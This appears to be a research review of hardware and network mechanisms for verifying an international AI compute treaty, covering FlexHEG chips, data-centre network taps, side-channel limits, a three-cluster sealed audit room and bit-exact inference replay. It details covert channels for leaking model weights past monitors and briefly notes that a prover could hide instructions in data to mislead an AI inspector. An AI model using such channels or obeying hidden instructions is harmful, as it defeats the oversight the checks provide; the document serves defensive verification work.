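Philanthropy has provided some of the funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited proposals to test the design's feasibility. A second call, *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, prioritized methods that check information locally, such as confirming which country a chip is in without revealing its exact location. Chipmakers may also have a commercial reason to take part. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy proposal from the American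 think tank IFP, suggests that verifiable chips could allow wider exports with guarantees about how the chips are used.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for the four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting combining the results and testing them in data centres.

### How long a new chip generation takes

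Replacing a generation of hardware would take years, even with more money. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would take one to four years to build FlexHEG into all leading AI chips. The previous generation would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts or new firmware to existing designs could take two to four years if they fitted in easily.

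Older chips would still matter to a treaty after companies stopped using them for their best models. Chipmakers have already sold millions of chips without a guarantee processor, and a state would need fewer of them to train a dangerous model as algorithms improved.

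## Fitting network taps and seals to existing data centres

A treaty signed in the next few years would mostly cover AI chips already in use, which have no guarantee processor and do not log their weights. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI researcher Cankaya proposes leaving the chips as they are and monitoring the cables that connect them to the outside world. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell.

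A chip is useful to its owner only if instructions get in and results get out. The verifier therefore fits network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data link, to every cable that leaves a group of chips. If the owner can later explain all the recorded traffic, it has few ways to benefit from secret work on those chips. Nobody has to trust the AI chips, but the verifier must be sure that no data can bypass the taps.

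### One request, from the user to the audit

Suppose a user asks a chatbot in a monitored data centre to translate a letter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device that would record the exchange. The request usually arrives encrypted, and a server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The gateway sits just behind that server, so it handles readable text. It passes the request to the chips, which produce the translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tokens return to the user through the same gateway.

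The gateway handles this request as part of one continuous stream that also contains other users' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands. It divides the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and computes a hash of each group. If a group contains 150 packets with one token each, and the translation takes 120 tokens, the first hash covers the whole translation and the first 30 tokens of another user's answer.

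The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre. A splitter, a piece of glass that divides light between two fibres, sends the prover an identical copy. The prover can calculate the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else. Both sides store the hashes and their arrival times. The gateway adds no timestamps, because a malicious gateway could hide information in their last digits.

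The prover keeps the plaintext and a list of the requests and answers behind each hash. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover loads the data into an isolated auditing environment. The environment hashes the data again, checks the data against the declared work and releases only a verdict. If the data are missing or the hashes differ, the prover fails the check. If one hash in a thousand had a false explanation, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. A mismatch can also come from a faulty disk or a software error, so the two states would need an agreed way to investigate before either accused the other of cheating.

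The prover has to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues assume a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with each token taking up 200 bytes once the software has packaged it for sending. That comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 large hard drives. They consider this pessimistic because most of the packaging is repetitive and compresses well. They estimate that the drives would cost less than 1% of what the data centre costs.

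Each hash also has to cover enough text that the verifier cannot recover the text by hashing guesses until one matches. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier would need at most about 200,000 guesses, one for each token in a typical model's vocabulary. A chip built for bitcoin mining could try about 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If about 1,000 tokens were plausible at each position, that would be enough to work out a sequence of nearly seven tokens. Hashing 100 packets at a time makes guessing infeasible.

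### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The verifier relies on the gateway's hashing processor, so the prover will suspect the processor of leaking secrets. Comparing the hashes rules out extra data, but a malicious processor could still leak information through the exact timing of its messages or slight changes in the light. The prover therefore adds its own device to the fibre, which converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it as fresh light at regular or random times. The verifier might then worry that this device alters the hashes, so a second splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the verifier's processor for comparison.

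Both sides need to trust only the splitters and similar simple optical parts. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. This is far easier than checking a processor for hidden circuits.

The traffic to and from the users needs similar treatment, because the sender can freely fill in some fields in every packet's header. A sender who chose between port numbers 5000 and 5001 for each of 1,000 requests a second could send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day without changing the text of the requests. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. Since either side could hide messages in numbers it chose alone, each first commits to a number, then both reveal theirs and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds packets for about ten milliseconds and releases them in a fixed pattern, so that their timing and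 order carry as little information as possible.

### Why the taps go at the edge

An AI data centre has several networks. The front-end network carries traffic between the chips and the outside world. A storage network connects the chips to the disks that hold models and training data, and a compute network connects the chips to each other.

Front-end traffic is surprisingly modest. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates it for a unit of 32 servers with 256 H100-class chips, based on performance figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second, and Cankaya allows 250 bytes for each:

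385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second

A cheap network card could handle the traffic that the whole unit sends to its users. A single H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, more than 9,000 times as much. The front-end traffic is also more meaningful because it consists of prompts, answers, commands and files. The compute network carries long lists of intermediate results, from which an auditor can learn little about the purpose of the work without knowing which job they came from.

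Taps on the other networks would still provide useful evidence. Cankaya thinks it is plausible to hash all the storage traffic, which would reveal when the chips load a model, read training data or save a checkpoint. He considers only random sampling practical on the compute network. Sampled results could identify individual calculations, which would help if the owner hid messages in the front-end traffic.

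The short copper cables inside racks are the hardest to tap, because the simple splitters that work for light don't work for the fast electrical signals in these cables. Manufacturers would have to add a copying function to their network switches, or engineers would have to insert extra chips into the cables, each of which would delay the signal by at least about 60 nanoseconds. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach production. The groups of chips that copper connects are also growing, from 72 in Nvidia's current racks to 576 in a coming design, so optical taps will miss more of the traffic.

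### Small perimeters for inference, large ones for training

The verifier has to draw a perimeter around each group of chips and tap every link that crosses it. For inference, the perimeter can be as small as one pod of a few hundred chips. Even a single modern rack has enough memory for two copies of the largest models, so the chips can exchange intermediate results inside the pod, and only prompts, answers and occasional files have to cross the perimeter.

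Operators often use one set of chips to read prompts and another to write the answers, with a fast connection between the two. If the two sets are in different pods, the perimeter has to include both pods, or the verifier has to tap the fast connection as well.

Training needs more space inside the perimeter because all the chips work on the same set of weights. Each chip processes a different part of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results before the next step, which sends enormous amounts of data across the whole cluster. The verifier must either draw the perimeter around the entire cluster or tap the much faster links inside it.

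A large perimeter gives the owner more freedom to cheat, since the chips inside can exchange any data without crossing a tap. Google can connect more than 9,000 TPUs in one pod. If they are TPUv7 chips, they equal about 20,700 H100s and could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in two weeks. Taps between pods would record none of the traffic among those chips. A separate unit of 256 H100s would need more than three years for the same run. A treaty could therefore require small perimeters for most chips and allow large ones only at declared training sites, where inspectors could concentrate their efforts.

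Perimeter taps cannot stop a secret job from running, but they make it hard to get the results out, and they give auditors records to compare with the chips' capacity. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of the available computing time, little is left for undeclared ones.

Another retrofit would enforce small perimeters by limiting the speed of the connections between them. Petrie and colleagues considered the same kind of cap for new chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference. It also reports that Amodo Design, an engineering firm working on verification hardware, has built a prototype that uses network cards with their own processors to limit the connection speed of individual server trays. Limiting conn speed is simpler than recording traffic, but it does not reveal what the chips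 are doing within the limit.

### Why a trickle is tolerable

An owner might try to send data around the taps by radio, by sound or through the power cables. Cankaya's MIRI survey, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), recommends limiting these side channels to a few thousand bits per second. Blocking them completely would be much more expensive, and some very slow signals can pass even through metal walls.

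A few thousand bits per second is too little to move a large model. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion weights of eight bits each would take:

(70 × 10⁹ × 8) ÷ 5,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years

A one-terabyte model, the size of the leading openly published ones, would take about 50 years to leak. Chips that train a model together in the usual way exchange far more data than this leak could carry, so an owner could not use it to secretly join several pods into one training cluster.

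The defence rests on a standard formula for the most information a channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal walls and filters, or add noise with a jammer. Limiting a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals far more than that, but one for an AI pod would be harder to seal because it would need openings for cables, cooling air and water.

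However, a leak of 5,000 bits per second could still carry about 100 words of ordinary English every second. A state secretly using a permitted model to plan a cyberattack would not need more. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden computing combined with very small outgoing messages as the main remaining risk, and say it calls for separate checks on how much computing the chips have done. Limiting leaks therefore protects much better against secret training across several pods, or the removal of a finished model, than against secret use of a model already inside.

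For now, the worst leak would pass straight through the taps. Auditors who repeat a model's calculations may have to allow for small hardware differences, and an owner could choose its answers so that these differences spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that gives:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

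This is 8,000 times the leak of 5,000 bits per second in the earlier example, and enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy with inference and the owner controls every answer. More accurate replay would shrink the leak. Until then, expensive walls and filters would block a much smaller leak while this one remained open.

Faking hardware failures would be a far less useful way to hide messages. A cluster of that size might have 96 failures a day, and each could encode about 13 bits in the point at which an answer breaks off, for a total of around 1,000 bits a day. Auditors could also look for suspicious patterns in the failures.

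### Sensors, seals and guards

The survey gives an example of how to protect a unit of eight Nvidia racks. Builders put a sheet-metal enclosure around the unit and metal sheets between the racks. Inside, a jammer produces radio noise while an antenna picks up any unexpected signals. The verifier controls both, so it can subtract the known noise from the antenna's readings or briefly switch off the jammer at a time the owner cannot predict. Similar equipment works for sound. Filters on the power cables and breaks in the cooling pipes block other paths, and a glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

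In Cankaya's design, these sensors send the verifier only an alarm, because recordings from a microphone, for example, could be used for spying. Guards or cameras would watch the cabling of the taps and sensors continuously, and both sides would test random samples of the sensors and optical parts.

Access control is just as important, because a person carrying a storage drive can move more data in a minute than a weak radio signal can in years. Guards and cameras would monitor who enters and which machines they touch. The survey suggests using inspection teams from several organisations, whose members would also watch each other.

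Seals would help protect the equipment between inspections. For example, a manufacturer could embed a filter's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles, and the verifier could record the particles' exact positions. Anyone who cut the device open would have to recreate that random pattern to hide the damage. This method cannot reveal changes made before sealing, so inspectors would also need to compare some devices with the approved design.

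Power meters offer a rough check on the owner's declarations. A unit of 256 H100s that draws 250 kilowatts, or around 1 kilowatt per chip, is not idle, even if its owner has declared that it is. According to Cankaya, Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that used readings of power, temperature, memory and chip activity to classify jobs as training or inference. But such readings normally come from the owner's hardware, so a treaty would need meters that the verifier had installed or could test.

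Inspectors could also X-ray components, open servers to look for undeclared parts, and take a few machines apart completely. At the survey's assumed price of $4 million per rack, destroying ten racks would cost $40 million. States would probably reserve destructive inspections for small samples or serious suspicions. Even a small chance of such an inspection may deter an owner who wants to appear compliant, because finding a single hidden transmitter would expose the cheating.

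The survey took three weeks, and nobody had built its example setup by the time it was published. Cankaya expects that defenders could gain the advantage in a guarded facility, but is less sure whether inspectors could find devices that a state had hidden deep inside its hardware. A red team would have to test a prototype before either government could rely on it.

### What stock exchanges and wiretaps have shown

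Taps are already common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses 60 Arista devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp the traffic on its network. European financial rules require such records, and some traders have good reasons to hide what they do. In telecommunications, about 100 American service providers use a probe from Subsentio for lawful interception. Until May 2026, American rules also called for federal civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep complete copies of network traffic for 72 hours.

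These examples are good evidence that taps can work on busy networks, with commercial models handling up to 400 gigabits per second. They are weaker evidence that a treaty tap would be secure, because it would have to satisfy two governments that each suspect the other of tampering with it. A stock exchange can choose its own equipment, and a telephone company does not have to prove to a foreign government that its probe is genuine.

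Prototypes exist for parts of this problem. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing, but their design relies on one trusted party to control the switch. Cankaya and colleagues have run their gateway only as a Python simulation. It handled about 39 million bits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of one 100-gigabit link, but they expect specialised hardware to be fast enough.

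### Optical splitting and the traffic nobody has counted

Amodo Design has compared several kinds of tap, concentrating on how much light the links can spare, how reliable the taps are and how much delay they add. Having enough light is a particular concern for passive taps on the storage and compute networks. FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* explains that dividing a signal in two causes a loss of 3 decibels, so each half gets at most 50% of the light. The receiver needs a minimum amount of light to read the data without too many errors.

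Amodo is investigating whether splitting the light works under realistic conditions on links that carry 53 to 112 billion symbols per second. If too little light remains, engineers might have to amplify the signal after the split, but amplifiers add noise. Some data centres use multimode fibre, a cheaper type for short distances, and no suitable amplifier exists for it. Their owners would probably have to replace the transceivers at both ends of the link. Newer data centres increasingly use single-mode fibre, which is easier to tap.

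The gateway at the edge avoids this problem because it receives the main traffic and retransmits it at full strength. The main uncertainty is what that traffic contains. Cankaya's estimate counts only the answers sent to users, but real front-end traffic also includes software, log files and administrators' sessions. The volume is probably still manageable. He calculates that about 150 mid-range programmable chips could hash everything entering and leaving a data centre with 200,000 AI chips, even if the traffic were a hundred times his estimate.

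Explaining all that traffic will be harder, because auditors cannot repeat last month's fan speeds or processor temperatures to check them, as they can with a translation. An owner could hide messages in such readings, so a treaty would have to limit how much of this data leaves the facility. Cankaya thinks a well-designed gateway might restrict hidden messages to roughly 100 bits per second, but nobody has tested this figure on real data-centre traffic. He considers this figure the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough.

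Encryption could make it even harder to audit chips' work from outside. Usually the owner has the keys and can give them to the auditing environment after a session ends. With some forms of confidential computing, the keys stay inside the hardware and even the owner cannot read them. The taps would still produce valid hashes, but the auditors could not decrypt the hashed data. This kind of encryption also helps chips attest to their work, and Cankaya expects Nvidia to extend it to more of the links inside data centres.

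## Auditing secret workloads on hardware neither state trusts

The network taps give the verifier only hashes. To check that the hashed data match the declared work, a machine has to read the data, including prompts, answers and sometimes model weights. Neither side will trust a machine built by the other. The prover will fear that the verifier's machine copies the weights of the prover's best model, or war plans that passed through the data centre, and sends them home. The verifier will fear that the prover's machine reports a clean result whatever the data contain. Cankaya designs for the worst case on both sides, in which each government works with all of its country's companies and has the best hackers in the world.

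Companies face a milder version of this problem. A safety evaluator wants to hide its test questions from the developer so that they don't end up in training data, while the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from a safety benchmark. The model and the questions both went into an enclave (the sealed-off area that confidential computing creates) on a server with an Nvidia H100. Each side could check the enclave's attestation first.

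This protection fails if the cloud provider and the chipmaker work together. In the trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the attestations. Google also could not open all of its code to inspection without a major rewrite, and the evaluators accepted that. Such an arrangement may be good enough between companies with contracts and reputations to protect, but under a treaty the verifier has to assume that the state's cloud provider and chipmaker are colluding. Commercial enclaves are also getting weaker against physical attack because their makers have favoured speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey.

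### Why a chip that both states trust is so hard to make

*Trusted Chips*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, lists three things that "trusted" might imply about a chip: it always performs to its specification, it contains no defects or malicious changes, and its critical production steps took place outside an adversary's control. The same chip can hardly meet the last condition for two rival states. A factory that China cannot influence is probably one that the United States can, and so few companies can make advanced chips that there is little choice of neutral manufacturers.

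Testing does not prove that a chip is trustworthy either. Manufacturers test whether a chip does what its designers intended, but a verifier also needs to know that it does nothing else. A hidden circuit might stay inactive until it receives one particular input among trillions. The risk of such hardware Trojans is greatest during design and manufacture, according to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), so a chip may be compromised long before an inspector sees it.

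Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant a Trojan in a chip without adding a component or altering the layout. The attacker instead changes the dopants, the traces of other elements that chipmakers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. This could, for example, make the chip's random numbers predictable, so that the attacker could guess its secret keys. Cankaya considers such changes nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. An attacker could also hide a malicious circuit in a design block that the chipmaker licenses from another firm, or swap a die during packaging. Cankaya and colleagues point out that software updates cannot fix these attacks.

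Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for three decades. An inspector can check whether an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurements would also reveal design secrets. The CIVET system put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. Simple hardware that both sides could examine ran jointly developed software on the measurements and released only a pass or fail. A similar system, TRIS, used custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

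According to Cankaya, this work never produced a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than an extremely minimal chip. Such a chip is enough for checking a warhead, which involves one narrow question about one object. It is far too slow for an AI audit, which has to repeat the calculations of models with billions of weights.

### Three clusters in a sealed room

Cankaya proposes that each state bring a machine it trusts, so that the two don't have to find one they both trust. His auditing environment contains at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. The clusters come from separate supply chains and run different software. All sit in an isolated room inside the prover's data centre, so the secret data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

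An audit starts when the verifier sends in a random selection of hashes over an optical link. The link is one-way because the sending device has no light detector and the receiving device has no laser. The prover can watch the fibre through splitters to check that nothing travels back. The prover then supplies the data behind the hashes, and more splitters deliver identical copies to all three clusters. Each cluster hashes the data again, repeats the declared calculation and checks the work against the treaty's rules.

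The clusters then compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If they find no problem, the result may be just the list of hashes that passed; otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The result leaves through the same kind of retransmitter and splitters as the gateway's hashes.

A cheat could get a false pass out of the room only by making all three clusters give the same wrong answer, so the verifier only has to trust its own cluster. The prover has similar protection because it can block any message that its own cluster would not have sent. An attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the room, but each attempt in the real room would have to defeat every layer at once.

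All this depends on the clusters having different weaknesses. If they shared flawed software, one attack could work on all three. Separate supply chains are also hard to arrange, since TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips. An American cluster and a third party's cluster would probably both contain TSMC chips, so China might not consider them independent.

The room has not been built, but parts of it have precedents. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft compare the outputs of duplicate computers, usually to catch faults rather than sabotage. In the TrustGuard research project, a small "sentry" circuit checked a processor's results before they could leave the computer. The prototype sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make a mathematical proof of its correctness realistic. But TrustGuard needs one sentry that everyone trusts, and rival states have no such shared component.

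*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes simpler arrangements in which one party's computers run inside an enclosure controlled by the other. The prover could repeat the work on its own machines inside the verifier's enclosure, which would stop the prover from feeding in prepared answers. Alternatively, the verifier could repeat the work on its machines inside the prover's enclosure, which would stop the secrets from getting out. The paper also considers zero-knowledge proofs, which would make the enclosure unnecessary if they became fast enough.

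### Using a fast machine that might lie

The supply-chain problem becomes easier if a state does not have to trust its fast chips. Cankaya splits each cluster into an instructor and an executor. The executor is an ordinary AI server, possibly with foreign chips. The instructor is a small, slow device that the state has built itself and that does only simple jobs, such as comparing bits and checking signatures.

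Suppose the prover declares that a certain model answered a certain prompt with a 120-token translation. The instructor gives the executor the model and the prompt, but not the translation. The executor runs the model and returns its result, which the instructor compares with the declared translation. A dishonest executor can't copy the translation because it hasn't seen it, so it has to run the model to pass the check.

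Only the instructor needs a trusted supply chain. The instructor could use older, simpler chips, which more countries can make. The method works only if an honest executor can reproduce the original result exactly, which is difficult for AI calculations.

The prover could still get around the blinding, because it supplies the inputs. It could hide the false answer in the prompt and plant a circuit in the executor that recognises it. The verifier could reduce this risk by repeating some checks on chips from makers that the prover cannot influence. Blinding also does not keep the model and prompts secret from the executor, which processes them unencrypted and so has to stay inside the sealed room.

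### How a fault can leak a secret

A verifier that can choose the audit program could learn a lot from pass or fail results alone. It could write a program that fails whenever the first bit of the model's weights is 1, then another that tests the second bit, and so on. Audit programs should therefore run only if both states have signed them. Some rules require an AI inspector's judgement, for instance on whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack. A protocol called *Agentic Witnessing* restricts such an inspector to four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer can still reveal up to two bits, and the prover could try to mislead the inspector with instructions hidden in its data.

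A machine can also leak information by breaking down. Suppose the verifier's cluster secretly contains a program that gives a wrong verdict if the prover's model helps to guide missiles. If it does, the clusters disagree and no verdict leaves the room. The verifier learns from the missing verdict that the model has this use, while the prover sees only a fault that a bad memory chip might have caused. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit, and says the states need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

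This limit works as a leakage budget. The total leak can exceed one bit per fault, because a malicious cluster can also choose which checks to spoil. If there are n checks in a month and the budget allows k faults, the most that the pattern of faults can carry is:

bits = log₂(C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k))

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k checks out of n. With 3,000 checks, the limit is 11.6 bits if one fault is permitted and 32 bits if three are.

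A budget of zero would cause constant false alarms, because compliant machines sometimes fail checks too. The table uses an illustrative accidental failure rate of one check in a thousand. It gives the smallest budget that accidental failures would exceed in fewer than 0.4% of months, or at most about once in twenty years.

| Checks a month | Share of false records found with 95% probability | Faults allowed | Largest possible leak a month |
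|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 | 15 bits |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 77 bits |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 45 | 483 bits |

At 77 bits a month, a model with 70 billion eight-bit weights would take about 600 million years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take just over three months, so the prover should not bring any key that protects other secrets into the room. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in this room, whereas at the prover's own servers he only wants leaks kept small enough to make undeclared AI work impractical. He thinks much stricter protection is practical for the room because it may need to hold only three racks.

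The states could cut the leak further by releasing one verdict for the whole month, which leaves only one message to withhold. But any accidental fault would then delay the entire month's verdict. Repeating the failed check would help, though a malicious cluster could fail again and use the number of retries as another signal. Cankaya leaves open how many failures and retries, if any, states should accept.

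### Could an open design earn trust?

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to making general-purpose processors or AI chips that rival states can both trust. He assumes that nobody can prove a complex chip has no hidden flaws when the attacker has a government's resources. He also wants a system that states can install quickly, but securing a chip's supply chain takes years, even when only one government has to trust the result. If redundant machines and simple optical parts are enough for verification, trying to develop a mutually trusted chip is an unnecessary risk.

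The FlexHEG design depends on trusted hardware because it puts a guarantee processor next to every AI chip. Aarne and Petrie agree that existing commercial security chips would often not be secure enough, because chipmakers hurry to release new products and buyers are poorly placed to judge their security. They propose an unhurried, open design process in which experts from rival states make the designers justify every choice. They cite old suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A designer would find it harder to hide such a weakness if other states could reject any choice that lacked a convincing reason.

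Aarne and Petrie would start with an interim standard based on existing technology. Open projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design, could provide parts of the permanent version. Aarne and Petrie expect the guarantee processor's logic and software to be relatively easy to check. The tamper-proof enclosure may need a new joint design, because physical protection is less mature than cryptography.

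Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc make its own guarantee processor if states still can't trust a common design. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. One bloc could also build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Duplication might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The circuit that compares the two processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

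This fallback is close to Cankaya's own approach, so the disagreement is mainly about manufacturing. Baker and colleagues noted that comparing a finished chip with its published plans remains an unsolved problem, and a chip with a dopant Trojan could match the plans and still be malicious. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body oversee production, which requires trusting the inspectors in the factory.

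Under Cankaya's design, both states still have to trust the guards, the walls and the inspection of the optical parts. In the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the states would at least need a chip-tracking method they both trusted, or the prover could build a data centre without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agreed but called this a separate and mostly political problem. The design also lacks one of FlexHEG's main attractions, the ability to stop a forbidden run as it happens.

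Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They find no single technique protects a chip well enough, but propose combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral bodies to carry them out. Cankaya and colleagues likewise accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add a layer of protection, as long as the system does not depend on it.

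For an early treaty covering chips already in use, Cankaya has the stronger case, because his design can work whether or not both sides could ever trust a complex chip. Open designs are still worth developing, and the instructors would be a good place to use them, because instructors are simple enough to examine and each state needs to trust its own.

### Military data centres

The prover has the most to lose from audits of its military computing, which is also where the verifier has the most to fear from gaps in those audits. The states could exempt military sites, allow restricted checks there, or include them fully.

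An exemption for secret workloads is the easiest option to negotiate, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because a government could move any project to an exempt site by calling it military. An exempt site with 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under six days. Limiting exempt sites to 1,000 H100s in total would stretch that run to about 290 days, but inspectors would have to count the chips going in. The cap would also be too loose to enforce a ban on training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, since the exempt chips could reach that threshold in a month.

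Under restricted checks, inspectors might count the chips, measure the power supply and confirm that only slow links connect small groups of chips, without auditing the data. Like the caps on links described earlier, these checks could support a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, but inspectors could not use them to tell what a military was doing with a finished model. The prover would also have to reveal the site's location and computing capacity, which would be useful to an enemy in a war.

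Of these options, only full inclusion could check compliance with rules about use, such as a ban on certain cyberattacks. But it would also put a foreign state's cluster in a room with unencrypted military data. A fault budget acceptable to a chatbot company might be unacceptable there, since a single leaked bit could confirm that a site was preparing an attack. Few militaries seem likely to agree until the auditing environment has withstood years of hostile testing on civilian data.

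Many data centres are not purely military or civilian. In an August 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, an American security-policy site, Mark Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A state could move its military work to separate groups of chips before inspectors arrived, but the verifier would learn from the size of those groups how much computing the state's military used.

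### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Daley argues that such trade-offs occur throughout AI verification. Any additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Limiting that exposure leaves the verifier less certain, and domestic opponents can use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI analysis helps a verifier detect cheating, but it also helps the verifier infer things the treaty was never meant to reveal.

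He compares this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were wanted because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

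Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what the other side collected, kept and received. He doubts that anyone has yet shown this is possible against a hostile state.

In theory, Cankaya's design comes close to meeting this test for the content of the data. The verifier receives hashes and short verdicts, and the prover sees a copy of every message. As Daley predicts, more assurance exposes more information. Going from 300 to 3,000 checks a month lets the verifier find false records that are ten times rarer, but it also raises the largest possible leak through faults from 15 to 77 bits. That increase matters for military secrets but is negligible for model weights.

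His argument is stronger for metadata. The number of hashes arriving each hour would rise and fall with the data centre's traffic, unless the prover filled the gaps with dummy packets. If the prover labels groups of hashes as answers or file transfers, so that the verifier can choose what to audit, the labels reveal how it uses its chips. Daley warns that even a narrow set of compliance data, combined with satellite images and information on power use and hiring, could reveal a laboratory's schedule or how fast a state can mobilise its computing capacity. The sealed room does not protect this metadata, because the verifier sees it without opening any files.

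The prover's exposure is harder to judge because audit software will improve. Cankaya wants the prover to keep its records so that auditors can examine them later with better software. This should deter cheating, since a cheat cannot know what future software will find. But the prover also cannot know what the verifier might use that software to infer from information it already holds. The prover could refuse to sign a new audit program, but the verifier might take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

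Faults could also set off the political cycle that Daley describes, since a failed check does not show what caused it. Cankaya would test the system beforehand to learn how often accidental faults occur, but each step in investigating the remaining failures would reveal a little more about the secret workload. The states would still have to decide how many faults to tolerate, and engineers cannot make that decision for them, just as seismologists could not choose between three inspections and seven.

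## Re-running workloads: what the experiments have measured

The sealed room would check a declared job by running it again and comparing the results. This is simple only if an honestly declared job gives the same result every time, and on AI chips it often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model, set to always choose the most likely next token, received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

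### Why honest machines disagree

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split sums of thousands of numbers among many small circuits. The order of addition depends on the chip's design, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

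Such differences are tiny, but they can change which word a model produces. If the model gives "start" a score of 7.32 and "begin" a score of 7.31, a rounding difference may reverse their order. An auditor who cannot reproduce the original rounding has to accept either word. A dishonest owner could then choose "begin" to send a 0 and "start" to send a 1, and the answer would still pass the audit. The same tolerance could hide changes to the software that free up computing time for undeclared work.

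### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tried to make this tolerance unnecessary. He found that rounding on Nvidia chips is usually predictable if the owner records five things:

- the chip model;
- the exact weights;
- how the owner divided the model among chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processed together.

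With these held fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit. Seven variants of Nvidia chip each gave identical results ten times in a row, and results from different copies of the same chip also matched. Only Kimi-K2-Thinking's results varied, because its software adds some partial results in whatever order the circuits finish.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier would not need the prover's type of chip. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers that he compared from one part of the model processing a 4,000-token text on an A100. It also matched a full pass through the model on an A100, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens. On the H100, L40 and L40S he checked only parts of the model. With a 100-token text on the H100, the program got 38% of the numbers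 in one step wrong, because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine that the program does not imitate.

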